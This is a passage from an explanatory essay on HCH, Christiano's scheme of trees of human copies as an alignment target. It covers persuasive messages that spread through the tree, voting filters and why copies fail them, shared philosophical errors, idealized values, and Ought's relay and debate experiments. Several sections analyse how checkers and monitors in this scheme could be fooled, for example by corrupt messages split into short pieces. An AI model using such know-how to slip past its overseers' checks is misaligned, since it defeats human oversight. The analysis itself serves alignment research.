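Voting suits this task because the checkers only have to say yes or no. It wouldn't work in an example Christiano gives, where a question has 99 good answers and one bad one, and the copies who choose good answers can't agree on which is best. A vote then can't single out the bad answer. The filter can also withhold a sound answer, because step 2 searches for a persuasive argument against the transcript and may find one when nothing is wrong. Withholding a sound answer is usually safer than releasing a corrupt one, but a filter that withholds too many sound answers makes HCH useless.

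### Checks by copies of the same person

The estimate assumes that the three checks fail independently, which is plausible for some failures. For example, Christiano writes in *universality and security amplification* that on one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. Two copies are very unlikely to have such a day at the same time, so he thinks a group of copies could probably bring the rate down to one day in a billion. But the assumption doesn't hold for situations that would corrupt any copy who met them.

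A persuasive message is a situation of that kind. By the time the filter sees a transcript that contains one, the message may already have persuaded a long series of copies of the same person. The checkers are more copies of that person, so the chance that it fools one of them is probably much higher than one in 100,000. If it is 30%, and the three checkers still react independently, at least two of them accept the message 22% of the time. At 50%, voting makes no difference. At 70%, the majority accepts it 78% of the time, so three checkers do worse than one. A commenter on an earlier version of Christiano's voting scheme also noticed that voting makes things worse on any input that usually causes a failure.

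Even these figures may be too optimistic. Three exact copies given the same transcript and argument in the same circumstances will presumably all reach the same verdict, so asking three times would be no better than asking once. Giving each checker different instructions would help. The first could look for flattery, the second for untested claims, and the third for answers that don't fit their questions.

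The checkers have advantages over the copies who believed the message. They know that something may be wrong, they have the best argument against the transcript in front of them, and they can divide the transcript into small parts. Christiano also hopes that filtered HCH will be ascription universal, so that if the copies were unknowingly carrying out a hostile plan, the filter would know whatever the plan relied on. This might work against a plan, but the worried house-buyer's case has no plan to discover, and a checker who is also a worrier would see three people reacting sensibly to a burglary problem.

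In safety systems, a backup can share the faults of the original. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, analyse a design whose two parts are deliberately different. One is an ordinary component that presumably has faults. The other is so simple and so thoroughly analysed that it may have none. In HCH, the second part could be a fixed rule with no person in it, such as one that lets a report on buses contain only a mark from 1 to 5. That rule would block a forecast about house prices, however persuasive it was.

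A commenter suggested relying on quantity instead, with 90% or 99% of the work going into supervision, incentives and training in clear thinking. HCH could do this, unlike any human organisation. Wentworth answered that HCH would have to do all this work itself, and that it seemed about as hard as solving the alignment problem.

### Reading less and testing more

Another defence is to limit what copies can read. The rule about marks from 1 to 5 is an extreme case of this. Saunders explored the idea in 2018, and reports that Christiano would guarantee only that messages of about six common English words are safe. It is hard to think of six words that would change a careful person's values.

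But a corrupt message can arrive in pieces. Another commenter pointed out that a short message only has to make the reader ask a question whose answer continues the process. "Ask what happens to prices soon" is harmless and only six words long, but ten such exchanges would allow an argument of sixty words. If HCH had outside enemies, they might also find an innocent-looking question that leads the copies to come up with the harmful argument themselves.

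The persuasion experiments give some idea of what a limit on length can do. In one condition, Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI models to about 50 words per message and made them take about a minute and a half to reply. The models' persuasive effect fell from 14 points to about 10, no better than that of debaters who had received extra coaching. Shorter messages also make the copies in HCH less capable.

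Contact with the outside world might help more. A commenter on Wentworth's post thought HCH is especially vulnerable to memetic selection because its copies so rarely test anything, and asked whether a tree of people who each had a laboratory would do better. Wentworth said he would be a lot more optimistic about that version. He didn't consider experiments strictly necessary, because what people already know about the world contains far more evidence than any experiment has produced. But he thought that without experiments, the copies would have to spend a huge part of their effort keeping in touch with reality.

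In the model, experiments lower p. If a copy can test half of the corrupt claims it would otherwise accept, and always rejects those that fail, a p of 20% becomes 10%, which is the threshold for ten questions. But selection would then favour claims that nobody can test. A copy can check a forecast of tomorrow's weather by waiting a day, but it can't check a claim about what would happen if the questioner ignored its advice. Wentworth also expects people to avoid tests they think their own answers would fail, and to blame another part of the tree when a prediction turns out wrong.

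### Who is in the tree

The value of p also depends on the person, because people react very differently to this kind of message. H could be a team, since the definition of HCH doesn't require a single human. One commenter suggested a small group that included Wentworth, Yudkowsky and Christiano, or different people on different levels of the tree.

A team would help with the filter in particular. Suppose the message that fools one checker 30% of the time fools each of two other people only 5% of the time, because it suits the first person's temperament. If the three react independently, a majority accepts the message about 3% of the time, compared with 22% for three copies of the first person. But the answers would no longer reflect one person's judgment. Team members may also want different things, which gives them reasons to mislead one another that copies of one person wouldn't have.

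When Wentworth first imagined a tree of his own copies, he thought most of them would politely refuse to take part, and the final answer might well be "lol nope". He was more hopeful about something like a society of his copies, who could form small teams, argue on forums and offer rewards for solving problems. He didn't think memetic selection would cripple them, because they would look out for exactly that sort of thing. But he wasn't confident about this, and he was much more pessimistic about most other people. He also distrusted his own optimism, because he expected most people to believe that a society of their copies would avoid the usual failures, and most of them to be wrong.

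## A hard philosophical question: whether copies share the same mistakes

Every copy makes some of the same mistakes from the start, so these mistakes don't need to spread through the tree. They are easiest to miss when nobody can check the answer. Suppose someone asks HCH what a very advanced AI should value. There is no agreed test for a theory of what is valuable, whereas Lean can check a proof, and someone who buys the wrong house will probably know after one winter. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer argues that we have a decent sense of what success would look like in aligning today's AI systems, but he thinks it would be hard to give a superintelligent AI sensible instructions, whether or not it wanted to obey.

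### What more copies can correct

Suppose copies vote on a yes-or-no question of this kind, and each copy has a 60% chance of being right. The chance that the majority is right depends on how their mistakes are related:

| Copies voting | Unrelated mistakes | Shared frame of mind | Identical mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 64% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 69% | 60% |
| 101 | 98% | 70% | 60% |

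A majority vote among a large enough group of copies is almost never wrong if their mistakes are unrelated, but adding a hundred more copies to the first doesn't help if they all make the same mistakes, because they all vote the same way.

The middle column is probably closer to HCH, where copies can work from different instructions but have the same personality. It assumes a 70% chance that the person thinks about the problem in a helpful way, in which case each copy is right 75% of the time. Otherwise, each copy is right only 25% of the time. Voting corrects for individual copies' mistakes but not for an unhelpful approach they all share, so even with a billion copies, the majority would be right only 70% of the time. The copy at the top also can't tell from the vote count whether the majority is right, because about 76 of the 101 copies will agree either way.

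Averaging has the same limit. Say the copies estimate how much weight an AI should give to animals, on a scale from 0 to 100, and assume for now that there is a correct figure. Each estimate is off by a shared error b plus a random slip of typical size s. The average of n estimates is then typically off by

√(b² + s²/n)

If b is 10 and s is 20, one copy is typically off by about 22, the average of a hundred copies by 10.2, and the average of a million by 10.0. Idealized HCH can use enough copies to make the random part of the error as small as needed, but adding copies doesn't reduce b.

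This is also why agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, argued that judging research is easier than doing it, and cited a figure that reviewers agree on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, considers that rate pretty terrible. When two reviewers disagree, one of them must be wrong, so at least 11.5% of the verdicts are mistaken, and more if both reviewers misjudged some of the papers they agreed on. Copies of a single reviewer would agree far more often without being any more accurate.

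### A frame of mind that every copy shares

Steiner thinks shared error makes HCH highly subject to "philosophical luck". In the version he considers, each copy has two weeks. If the person happens to be stuck in an unproductive frame of mind, every new copy starts in it too. The person will break up the question to suit that frame and then interpret the replies within it.

For example, suppose the person believes that pleasant experiences are all that matters. When asked what an AI should value, they ask their copies how to measure pleasure and weigh it against pain. One copy mentions that parents care what happens to their children after the parents die, which is hard to explain if only one's own experiences matter. The copy above it takes this as a remark about how pleasant it is to think of one's children doing well, and adds that to the list of pleasures. The final answer may be thorough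 and consistent, but nobody in the tree has seriously considered that something other than pleasant experiences might matter.

Steiner adds that people on average don't make much philosophical progress in two weeks. Idealized HCH could give each copy ten years instead. That would be enough time to learn calculus, but philosophers can easily defend their original view for longer than that.

A person who knows about this danger could tell the copies to search widely for arguments that might change their mind. Steiner expects this to turn up attractors, the messages that keep reproducing themselves in the tree, more readily than the truth. Even without attractors, most of the arguments that persuade the person could be wrong. Suppose the copies examine 1,000 arguments, of which ten are sound. The person finds five of the sound ones persuasive and dismisses the other five because they conflict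 too much with the person's existing beliefs. If 3% of the 990 unsound arguments also seem persuasive, the copy at the top sees about 35 persuasive arguments, about 30 of which are unsound. Searching another 9,000 arguments would add about 270 persuasive but unsound ones, and would help only if there were more sound ones to find.

Steiner concludes that such searches can't safely go very deep or be very adventurous, at least on subjective matters. One reader of his post thought ordinary human failings were probably a bigger problem for HCH than malicious messages.

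### Unreliable reasoners and missing values

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI safety and decision theory, has pressed the point about human failings hardest. In a 2023 discussion of *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI's announcement of its effort to align superintelligence, Christiano remarked that OpenAI's approach, unlike iterated amplification, didn't depend on the "goodness of HCH". Dai replied that he had found few discussions of whether HCH is good, and especially few positive arguments that it is. He asked Christiano how he reconciled HCH with the general unreliability of human reasoning.

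His main example was that most professional decision theorists are apparently "two-boxers". In Newcomb's problem, someone who predicts people's choices correctly 99% of the time offers you two boxes. An open box contains $1,000. A closed box contains $1 million if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and is empty otherwise. Two-boxers take both, because the contents are already fixed and the open box always adds $1,000. This follows from causal decision theory (CDT), which judges an act by what it causes. But people who take only the closed box get $990,000 on average, while two-boxers get $11,000.

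Dai thinks the two-boxers are mistaken, while they would say that he is and that the predictor simply rewards irrational people. Whichever side is right, many intelligent specialists have thought carefully about one small puzzle and got it wrong. An experiment can't settle the dispute, because both sides already agree on who ends up richer. If HCH consisted of copies of a two-boxer, it would presumably recommend CDT for an advanced AI, and any copy asked to check the recommendation would approve it.

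Dai asked Christiano to imagine what reason future historians would give for HCH having been a good thing for AI to approximate, even though human reasoning was so unreliable. He also asked who bears the burden of proof for the claims that OpenAI's approach relied on instead, about how teams of weak AI systems would fare against strong ones. In practice, he wrote, sceptics like him have to make convincing arguments if they want a lab to stop. But he thought that morally the labs should have much stronger theoretical foundations before they go ahead.

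The same could be said of HCH. Arguments about whether it is good tend to end undecided, but people can still train a system to approximate it. Dai's view of who should bear the burden of proof would be an odd standard for choosing a house, but it seems right when a wrong answer could be irreversible, as it could be if an advanced AI took its values from HCH.

Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, has a different reason for thinking that the humans in HCH don't guarantee its safety. His critique is about iterated amplification, but much of it also applies to idealized HCH. He thinks human preferences are underdefined, contradictory and easy to manipulate. A person who has to give an answer will resolve the contradictions somehow, and may lose a value because it didn't come to mind. Or they may ask for a world with friendship and love without describing these in enough detail, and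 get some empty ritual instead. More copies don't help much, because if one copy forgets a value, the others probably will too.

Armstrong also argues that alignment is usually conditional. Even people act in their own interests only in some circumstances, and someone who makes sensible decisions about their own life might not make sensible decisions if they had power over everyone else's. A commenter who had worked with Ought for a few months agreed that having humans in the system doesn't guarantee alignment, though it may help. The commenter hoped researchers could isolate the moral problems in a few specific questions and test those thoroughly.

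One of Armstrong's examples shows why that might be difficult. Whether an AI may kill a pigeon depends on whether the bird is a common pigeon in a city that has too many, or the last male passenger pigeon. A copy asked only about "a pigeon" can't know which it is. Someone has to send the context with the question, and deciding what context matters may be most of the moral problem.

Another commenter pointed out that Christiano doesn't need the copies to know the right values. They only have to try to be helpful and keep the user in control, which he calls corrigibility. The copies would not be corrigible if the person in HCH were a fanatic who cared more about their own aims. The commenter's reply is a good one for most questions, because the user can judge the results and change course. But if the user asks what an AI should value once it is too powerful for anyone to correct, the copies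 can only advise waiting or give their best answer, and the user may be no better at judging that answer than the copies are.

### Whether our own research has the same problem

The best reply to these worries is one a commenter made to Steiner about attractors. The commenter argued that a reliable imitation of us could solve any problem we could, and that if the imitation is bound to go wrong, so is our own research. On that view, Dai's historians could say that HCH was a good target because it reasoned no worse than the people who would otherwise have done the work.

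The commenter considered ways the argument might fail. Reliable imitation might be much harder than some other solution, or might come too late to be useful, but neither matters for idealized HCH. The imitated people might also work differently from us, for instance because they remember only two weeks of work. The commenter didn't think this was a serious problem if a copy can catch up in one week and make progress in the next.

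Steiner agreed that in theory imitated people could do any research we could do ourselves. But he pointed to the copies' shared psychology, their limited messages, and the pressure on them to produce an answer. A person doing their own research isn't expected to have an answer at the end of each day.

The commenter thought the copies could remove that pressure by choosing a better question, such as "What are the most useful thoughts about AI alignment I can come up with in a million rounds?" The copy who receives it asks another copy the same question with one round fewer, studies the reply, and spends the remaining time improving on it. The last copy in the chain just thinks for two weeks and writes down what it has. A million rounds come to about 38,000 years of work. If each copy spends a week catching up, about 19,000 years remain for new thought. The commenter admitted that copies would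 lose some intuitions that are hard to write down, but thought the loss would be modest.

Restarting creates another problem, which matters more for philosophy than for mathematics. Every copy starts with the person's original frame of mind. People who change their minds about ethics often do so over many years, and each change makes the next one possible. In the chain, a fresh copy has to get from the original view to the current one within a week, using only the notes. A copy who can't may reject the work of the previous 10,000 rounds because it sounds absurd. Restarting does offer some protection, since a copy who hasn't been drifting gradually towards a bad idea may find it easier to notice. But it makes progress depend on what can persuade one particular person in a week.

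The argument also needs more support for its step from "we" to HCH. Our own research comes from many people who disagree, including newcomers who don't share the habits of established researchers. An HCH made from one researcher should do as well as that researcher would with a great deal of help, but it may not do as well as the field. And even if HCH is no more likely to go wrong than the field, the argument doesn't show that the risk is low. Research that takes fifty years also gives people time to notice a mistake before they act on the result.

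### Replacing one person with many

The obvious remedy is to imitate a varied group. The commenter suggested everyone who works on AI safety, perhaps exchanging messages on a forum, but wouldn't include the whole world, because a system that predicts what people will write might predict the messages of a hostile AI. Idealized HCH doesn't have this problem, because it contains only the people we put in it.

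In the voting example, one person's copies never did better than 70%, however many there were, because the result depended on that person's frame of mind. Now suppose eleven people each have a 70% chance, independent of the others, of thinking about the problem in a helpful way. If each person's copies settle on one vote, the majority of the eleven is right 92% of the time.

But the eleven may share some mistakes. If there is a 10% chance that a shared mistake misleads them all, the figure falls to 83%, and adding more people could not raise it above 90%. People who work on AI safety have often read the same essays, so for them the chance could be higher than 10%.

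Some errors might be common to all humans. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, examine arguments that challenge our values because of their evolutionary origins. Natural selection favoured values that helped our ancestors leave descendants, whether or not those values were correct. For instance, it may explain why we care so much more about relatives than about strangers. If this origin is a reason to doubt a value, it is a reason for everyone, so a more varied group of people won't help. According to Dale and Saad, these arguments raise difficulties even for stating the alignment problem.

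Dai has more recently suggested going further by simulating a diverse range of civilizations and comparing the philosophical conclusions they reach. He describes himself as not very philosophically competent in an absolute sense, and thinks he may be too biased to be a good starting point for working out what a wiser version of him would want. He would start by using simple, secure programs to gather statistics, such as how many civilizations think they have solved ethics and how many different solutions they have found. He wouldn't read the civilizations' arguments at first, because they might be dangerously persuasive.

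Someone asked Dai why a civilization that could do all this would still be bad at philosophy. He answered that even a very competent civilization should want the check, because the resources it would use are tiny compared with a universe wasted on a philosophical mistake. The statistics could show that an answer that seems obvious to us is rare elsewhere, but someone would eventually have to read the arguments to judge whether the majority is right.

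### What would make an answer right

All these percentages assume that there is a right answer. If there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone wants, a tree of copies can be wrong about them, and so can every human. *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence*, a post from December 2025, argues that an AI that takes this possibility seriously can't be certain it should be aligned with humans, because many humans are philosophically incompetent and have probably diverged from any such truths. The copies in HCH could similarly doubt whether they should serve the person who asked the question.

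HCH fits more naturally with the view that Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, calls idealizing subjectivism, since Christiano proposed HCH as a way to specify a person's own enlightened judgment. On this view, something is valuable for you because an idealized version of you would value it, for example a version with all the relevant information and plenty of time to reflect. If every idealized version of you would share a judgment about what is valuable for you, that judgment can't be mistaken. HCH is one way of idealizing a person, and it goes wrong only if its conclusions differ from those of the right idealization.

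Carlsmith, who had found the view attractive, doubts that there is a single right idealization. The same person might end up with very different values depending on which books they read first or whom they met. He gives the example of an altruist who learns that a certain novel, which contains no falsehoods or errors of logic, would turn them into an egoist. The change looks like brainwashing to the altruist beforehand, but they would see it as an insight after reading the novel. This is a problem for the search through 1,000 arguments, where 30 of the persuasive ones were assumed to be unsound. If the search found something like this novel, there may be no neutral way to say whether it was an insight or a corrupting influence.

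Letting people choose how they are idealized relies on their present views, which may be confused or mistaken. To ask their idealized selves instead, we would first have to decide how to idealize them. The resulting person's approval of the process isn't enough either. Carlsmith notes that someone who brainwashed you into wanting only paperclips could probably make you grateful for it. Similarly, a considered judgment could survive further reflection because the process that produced it also led the person to approve of it.

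More copies don't settle the matter. Carlsmith imagines defining what is valuable for him as what ten copies of him would want after a thousand years, if another ten copies had approved every step. He then asks why not a hundred copies, a billion years, or another layer of checks. Someone would have to choose similar settings for HCH, such as how much time each copy gets and how many levels there are.

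Different idealizations might still agree. Anyone who could run HCH could test this by changing the time limit, the order of the questions, or the day on which the person was copied. If the answer stayed the same, it would depend less on the exact settings and on philosophical luck.

If the idealizations disagree, HCH can still rule some things out. Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that many of his idealized selves would want to eat as many bricks as possible, so devoting his life to that would be a mistake. But where they differ on something important, HCH's answer is only what one of them would say and has no special authority. Calling HCH aligned would then mean only that it serves one of the people the questioner might have become. Carlsmith would treat such selves as advisers and decide for himself which to listen to. He thinks he would be free to reject their advice even if they all agreed.

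A commenter on Carlsmith's essay argued that deferring to HCH is a safe bet only for people who don't yet know what they value. They gain a lot if the idealizations agree and lose nothing if they don't, but someone with firm convictions could lose something worth fighting for to a more or less arbitrary procedure. The commenter suggested that people with firm convictions could use reflection only to settle what they are unsure about. For example, someone who is certain that cruelty is wrong but has no settled view about animals could ask HCH only about animals and tell the copies to assume that cruelty is wrong. This would protect the conviction even if it is a mistake that all the copies share.

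## Relay programming: what experiments with people and the record of organizations show

Nobody can copy a person, but researchers can easily split a problem among people who each get only a few minutes. Ought ran such experiments until the end of 2019. They test whether people who each handle a small part can reach a correct answer together, so they provide evidence about competence.

### A puzzle in ten-minute turns

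In 2017, Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, turned Christiano's scheme into a game he called relay programming. The first player receives a programming puzzle by email and has ten minutes to write the email that the second player will receive. New players continue in the same way until someone solves the puzzle. Shlegeris imagined a list of tasks at the top of the email. One player might note down three possible approaches, the next three players would each investigate and summarise one, and another would read the summaries and choose an approach.

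His example came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing programs. If we rearrange the digits of 41,063,625, which is 345 cubed, we can make two other cubes. The task is to find the smallest cube whose digits can be arranged to make exactly five cubes, counting itself. Shlegeris didn't know how to do this, but was 75% confident that he could manage it in five hours.

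Before anyone had played the game, Shah predicted that a relay would take more than 50 times as long on this puzzle as he would take alone. If he also needed about five hours, that would be more than 250 hours of work, or more than 1,500 players. He suspected that the relay would never finish unless some player could solve the whole puzzle in one turn. He didn't fully trust this intuition, because it ignored clever strategies that players might develop over time.

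The puzzle shows why one player might matter so much. Two numbers have the same digits if sorting their digits gives the same result. For example, 41,063,625 and 56,623,104 (384 cubed) both become 01234566. A program can therefore go through the cubes, sort each one's digits, and look for a group of five that match. A player who thinks of sorting the digits can write this program in a few minutes without anyone's notes, while one who doesn't may leave several pages of notes that don't help the next person.

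### What happened in the relays

Ben Goldhaber ran the game for Ought in autumn 2018. Players shared a document for notes and a window for code. By December, Ought had counted 98 players and 281 ten-minute turns, about 47 hours of work, on 40 Project Euler problems. The players solved four. Goldhaber's later account also gives four solved problems, but lists 103 volunteers and 48 hours.

This result is less bad than it sounds, because many relays stopped before even an efficient team would have finished. The average problem got seven turns, or about 70 minutes of work, and Goldhaber thought one player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes. Dividing all the work by the four solved problems gives almost 12 hours each, which is eight to 35 times Goldhaber's estimate for one player. But this figure includes work on problems that a few more turns might have solved, and the four solved problems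 may have been the easier ones. Goldhaber concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than one person. Nobody tested Shah's figure of 50, since the longest relay had 41 players and he had expected to need 1,500.

In that longest relay, the players made substantial progress, but a small mistake survived to the end. One line of the code mishandled the first digit of a number, and after almost seven hours of work the program had become too complex for anyone to find the fault in ten minutes.

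Reading also used up much of the players' time. One player described opening a ten-page document of everything that others had tried, with no clear next step, and sometimes spending the whole turn reading it. This player made the most progress when the notes contained a task that didn't require understanding the rest of the problem, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime.

Wentworth often cites the relays as evidence against HCH. He heard about them from a participant and thought the turns lasted five minutes, though he wasn't sure. Ought's report says ten. He also heard that the notes were mostly useless and that somebody, usually the same person, would eventually ignore them and solve the whole puzzle in one turn. That may well be true of some relays, but Goldhaber describes a problem called Prize Strings, where three players in a row built on one another's work and got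 the right answer.

### Trees of readers

A relay is a chain, and its players can read everything that came before. Ought also tested trees, using an app called Mosaic that shows each person one question and the answers to its subquestions. Ought held seven one-hour sessions with groups of seven to ten people, many of them from AI research organizations. In six sessions, the participants tried to answer questions about short texts from the SAT, an American university entrance exam. They usually had 90 seconds for each piece of work.

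A question that took one person five to ten minutes took the tree at least one to two hours. The groups finished only a few questions, but Ought was confident that they could learn to answer such questions reliably with more practice and time. Ought suspected that the 90-second limit made people frantic, and it came to prefer limiting how much each person could read and write, for example to 400 characters.

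In March 2019 Ought switched from having people divide up a task to having them divide up the job of judging finished answers. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, as with a Sudoku, and if experts can already produce good answers, there is no need to reproduce their work in tiny steps. The trees of subtasks needed to do a whole task had also turned out to be enormous.

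In the new experiments, a judge had to decide what a music reviewer thought of an album, but could read no more than 650 characters. Two experts had read the whole review. One was honest, and the other tried to get the judge to accept a plausible wrong answer. Neither could misquote the text. The judge could ask up to six questions, and both experts answered each one. A different judge then used the same procedure to decide which of those answers was honest, and so on down the tree.

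Ought had hoped that good strategies would emerge as people played, but this mostly didn't happen. Players found tricks that worked for music reviews but for little else, and Ought concluded that a few people would have to work on strategies full time. The trees were also still too large. In one, 22 people did 195 pieces of work on 42 subquestions over more than two months and never reached an answer. Ought said it had not yet shown that the method worked reliably.

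### Judging arguments one step at a time

Ought's last experiment of this kind was much simpler and gave the clearest numerical results. Ought (2020) had an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert, write a claim about it that was either almost certainly true or almost certainly false, and build the best case for that claim. At depth 1, the case consisted of a few short quotes from the review. At depth 2, it consisted of several subclaims, each supported by its own quotes. A second expert added quotes as counterevidence.

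Judges who hadn't read the review each saw one step and estimated how likely it was to be valid. At least four people judged each step. The method accepted a claim only if every step in its tree passed. At depth 0, the judges saw only the claim and had to guess.

| Depth | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Share judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
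| 2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

The method was only a little more accurate than rejecting everything, which would have been right 51% of the time. The comparison between depths 1 and 2 matters most for HCH, but the difference is much too small to mean anything. Ought also chose the pass mark for each depth after seeing the data. With other pass marks, accuracy at depth 2 fell to between 55% and 59%.

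One of the false claims was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotes, Ebert called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". He meant that they were immature adults, and other parts of his review made this fairly clear, such as a mention that one of them had finished college. But this evidence was scattered over a page, and the second expert couldn't fit it into a 200-character quote. A judge who saw only the quotes had little chance of recognizing that the claim was false, though someone who read the whole review would not have been fooled.

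A larger tree could break the evidence about the characters' ages into further steps, but each extra step is another chance to reject a true claim. The depth-2 trees had 4.2 steps on average and accepted 10 of the 24 true claims. If every step had the same independent chance of passing, that chance was about 81%. At this rate, a true claim with 100 steps would pass about one time in a billion. Accepting nine in ten such claims would require each step to pass 99.9% of the time.

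Ought wanted to try trees of depth 5 and claims about whole collections of books, but it ended this line of experiments at the end of 2019. It then built Elicit, a tool that at first helped people make forecasts.

### How far the experiments resemble HCH

The people in these experiments differed from the copies in idealized HCH in many ways, and the differences don't all favour the same side.

| In the experiments | In idealized HCH | Effect on our estimate of HCH |
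|---|---|---|
| Strangers of very different skill shared the work | Copies have the same skills and habits | Too pessimistic |
| Turns lasted ten minutes in the relays and often 90 seconds in the SAT trees | A copy can have an hour, a day or longer | Too pessimistic |
| The average relay had seven turns | There is no limit on copies | Too pessimistic |
| The relays passed one document down a chain | Copies can work on separate subquestions | Too pessimistic |
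| Most players had little practice and no agreed method | The person can train for a month first | Too pessimistic |
| Project Euler confirmed a correct answer | Often nobody can check the answer | Too optimistic |
| Every relay player saw the whole problem | Most copies see only a small part | Too optimistic |
| An unusually good player could rescue the team | No copy is better than the others | Too optimistic |
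| Experts chose claims about films that suited a small tree | The question may not suit any tree | Too optimistic |
| The judges disagreed widely with one another | Copies tend to make the same mistakes | Too optimistic |

The short turns probably matter most, because a player who spends most of a turn catching up has little time left to add anything. Shah said he would have been significantly more optimistic about thirty-minute turns, even on somewhat harder problems. Shlegeris had wondered from the start how turn length would affect the slowdown. He thought ten-second turns would be hopeless and two-week turns far easier. But all the relays used turns of about ten minutes, so we can't tell how quickly performance improves as turns get longer.

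Disagreement among the judges made the results unreliable, but it also helped to catch false claims. The best result at depth 2 came from letting roughly the most sceptical judge decide each step, which passed if that judge thought it at least 23% likely to be valid. Averaging the judges' estimates would have let through more false claims, because most people tended to believe what they read. Copies of one person would presumably disagree much less, but a tree of exact copies also has no unusually sceptical member. Some copies could be told to be sceptical, but a person following that instruction may not notice what a naturally suspicious reader would.

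The relays are also a fairly close test of one proposal, a chain of a million two-week rounds in which each copy improves on the work of the one before. The chain would have much longer turns and a single author, which should help a great deal. It would still have to avoid passing on an error like the one that survived in the 41-player relay, and there would be no website on which to check the final answer.

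The relays mostly failed, but this is only weak evidence against HCH because people on both sides expected it. If someone hopeful about HCH gave the relays an 80% chance of failing and someone doubtful gave them 95%, their failure would multiply the odds in favour of the doubter's view by only 95/80, or about 1.2. As Shah remembers it, Ought deliberately chose hard tasks on which success would have been strong evidence for dividing up thought and failure only weak evidence against it. Ought called the early experiments exploratory and said that dividing up thought seemed neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard.

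### Companies full of well-meaning people

Wentworth thinks it was great that Ought tested the idea, but he also thinks anyone who had worked at a company with more than a dozen people could have predicted the result. He calls HCH "The Infinite Bureaucracy". In his experience, most bureaucrats are decent people who honestly try to help, but their organizations are still bad at hard problems. He therefore doesn't accept the usual defense of HCH, that bureaucracies fail because of office politics, which copies of one person wouldn't have. He wrote this as a deliberately one-sided rant and says his considered views are kinder, but he has defended the main argument at length.

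Wentworth's explanation is that there are few good places to divide a problem. Suppose a product designer who knows what customers want but can't program works with a good programmer who doesn't quite understand what the designer wants. Wentworth has worked in such teams and says that a designer who can also program does far better. Everyone on these teams wants the product to succeed, and companies have an enormous financial incentive to find a good way to divide the work. He thinks somebody would have got rich from a reliable general method if one existed.

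The argument from money is only partly convincing. A company couldn't use a method that requires a billion exact copies of one person, so we can't infer anything from the fact that no company uses one. But HCH also depends on the person finding the right questions to ask, and any company would pay well for a general method of finding them.

A commenter objected that companies with more employees tend to be worth more, often because different people work on different things. Wentworth replied that success often leads to hiring, rather than the reverse. He gave the example of Instagram, which he remembered having 13 employees when Facebook bought it for a billion dollars. He accepts that many problems divide well, since assembly lines work. But he thinks that people trying to solve a problem like AI alignment would probably meet at least one part that they can't divide without missing something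 crucial. Many examples of successful division are only weak evidence against this view, because one indivisible part could be enough to stop the tree from solving the whole problem.

### Whether shared aims would fix them

Dai, who is also sceptical of HCH, didn't think the record of companies showed much about it. As he understands them, economists' theories of why companies exist and why they waste effort all depend on people wanting different things. For example, an employee may exaggerate their contribution, or a supplier may hide a fault. If everyone had the same aims, most of the inefficiency these theories describe would disappear. Companies also have to economise on people, whereas HCH can use any number of coordinators.

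Wentworth read some of the same research and came to a different conclusion. He thinks the difficulty is often one of information. The price of flour gives a baker a reason not to waste it, but the baker also learns from the price how badly other people need flour, and would want to know that even if they cared only about the common good. Another commenter gave an example from a shared house early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The housemates trusted each other completely, but spent hours every week negotiating what each of them could do. Most of the negotiating stopped after they put a price on infection risk, at a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of catching the disease.

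Wentworth also pointed to small groups whose members largely share an aim. Most of the startups he had worked at had about 20 people, who weren't competing for credit but still had plenty of coordination problems. This is better evidence than large bureaucracies provide, but 20 people who believe in the same product are still very different from 20 copies of one person, because they have different salaries, skills and ideas of what the product is for.

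Economics has a theory of people with a single aim, the theory of teams, developed by Marschak and Radner. As the economist Theodore Groves describes it, team members may act on different information but all serve the organization's goal. They have no conflict of interest, so nobody needs an incentive to behave well, but they still have to coordinate their decisions when each knows something the others don't.

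A small example shows what shared aims leave unsolved. Suppose the house-buyer also needs a job, and wants to live and work in the same city. One copy looks for a house and another for a job. They give the best options these marks:

| | House | Job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| City A | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| City B | 8 | 9 | 17 |

If each copy reports only its favourite, the buyer gets a house in city A and a job in city B, even though neither copy was selfish or careless. The copy at the top can avoid this by asking both copies to score every city and adding up the scores. That takes more work, but idealized HCH has no limit on work. So Dai is right that unlimited honest labour solves a lot, but it doesn't solve this problem if the copy at the top never realises that the two searches affect each other.

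Dai asked why alignment and unlimited free labour wouldn't overcome the problems of real organizations. Wentworth's best answer came in a different discussion, where someone had argued that HCH could spend more than 99% of its effort on checking. Wentworth replied that more effort doesn't fix some mistakes. If a person can't tell a real expert from a prestigious fraud, they also can't tell who would be good at spotting the fraud, so hiring more advisers leaves them with the same problem. HCH has no frauds, but it may contain conflicting arguments that the person can't judge, and every copy they consult will have the same difficulty.

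His opponent answered that the people in HCH could be a hand-picked team who would try many approaches and criticise each other's work, much as scientists do. Wentworth thought this kind of reply was too easy, because for every problem with HCH, somebody says that the people can just do something about it. He wanted a full list of those things in advance, because if the team doesn't know what it might overlook, watching HCH work won't reveal it. This is a fair demand of anyone who claims that HCH is safe, but it is a weaker reason to think HCH is unsafe, since a careful team might still do most of what is on the list.

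### What changes when everyone is the same person

Wentworth has another complaint about companies that applies less well to HCH. He says software teams constantly misunderstand a problem and solve the wrong one, even when a manager has explained all of it. A question in English only roughly conveys what the asker has in mind, though an exact copy of the asker knows what they usually mean by a word and what they would find too obvious to mention. But the copy doesn't know what the asker has thought since it was made. If the asker has spent a day developing a new idea of what "safe" should mean, a new copy will read the word in the old way.

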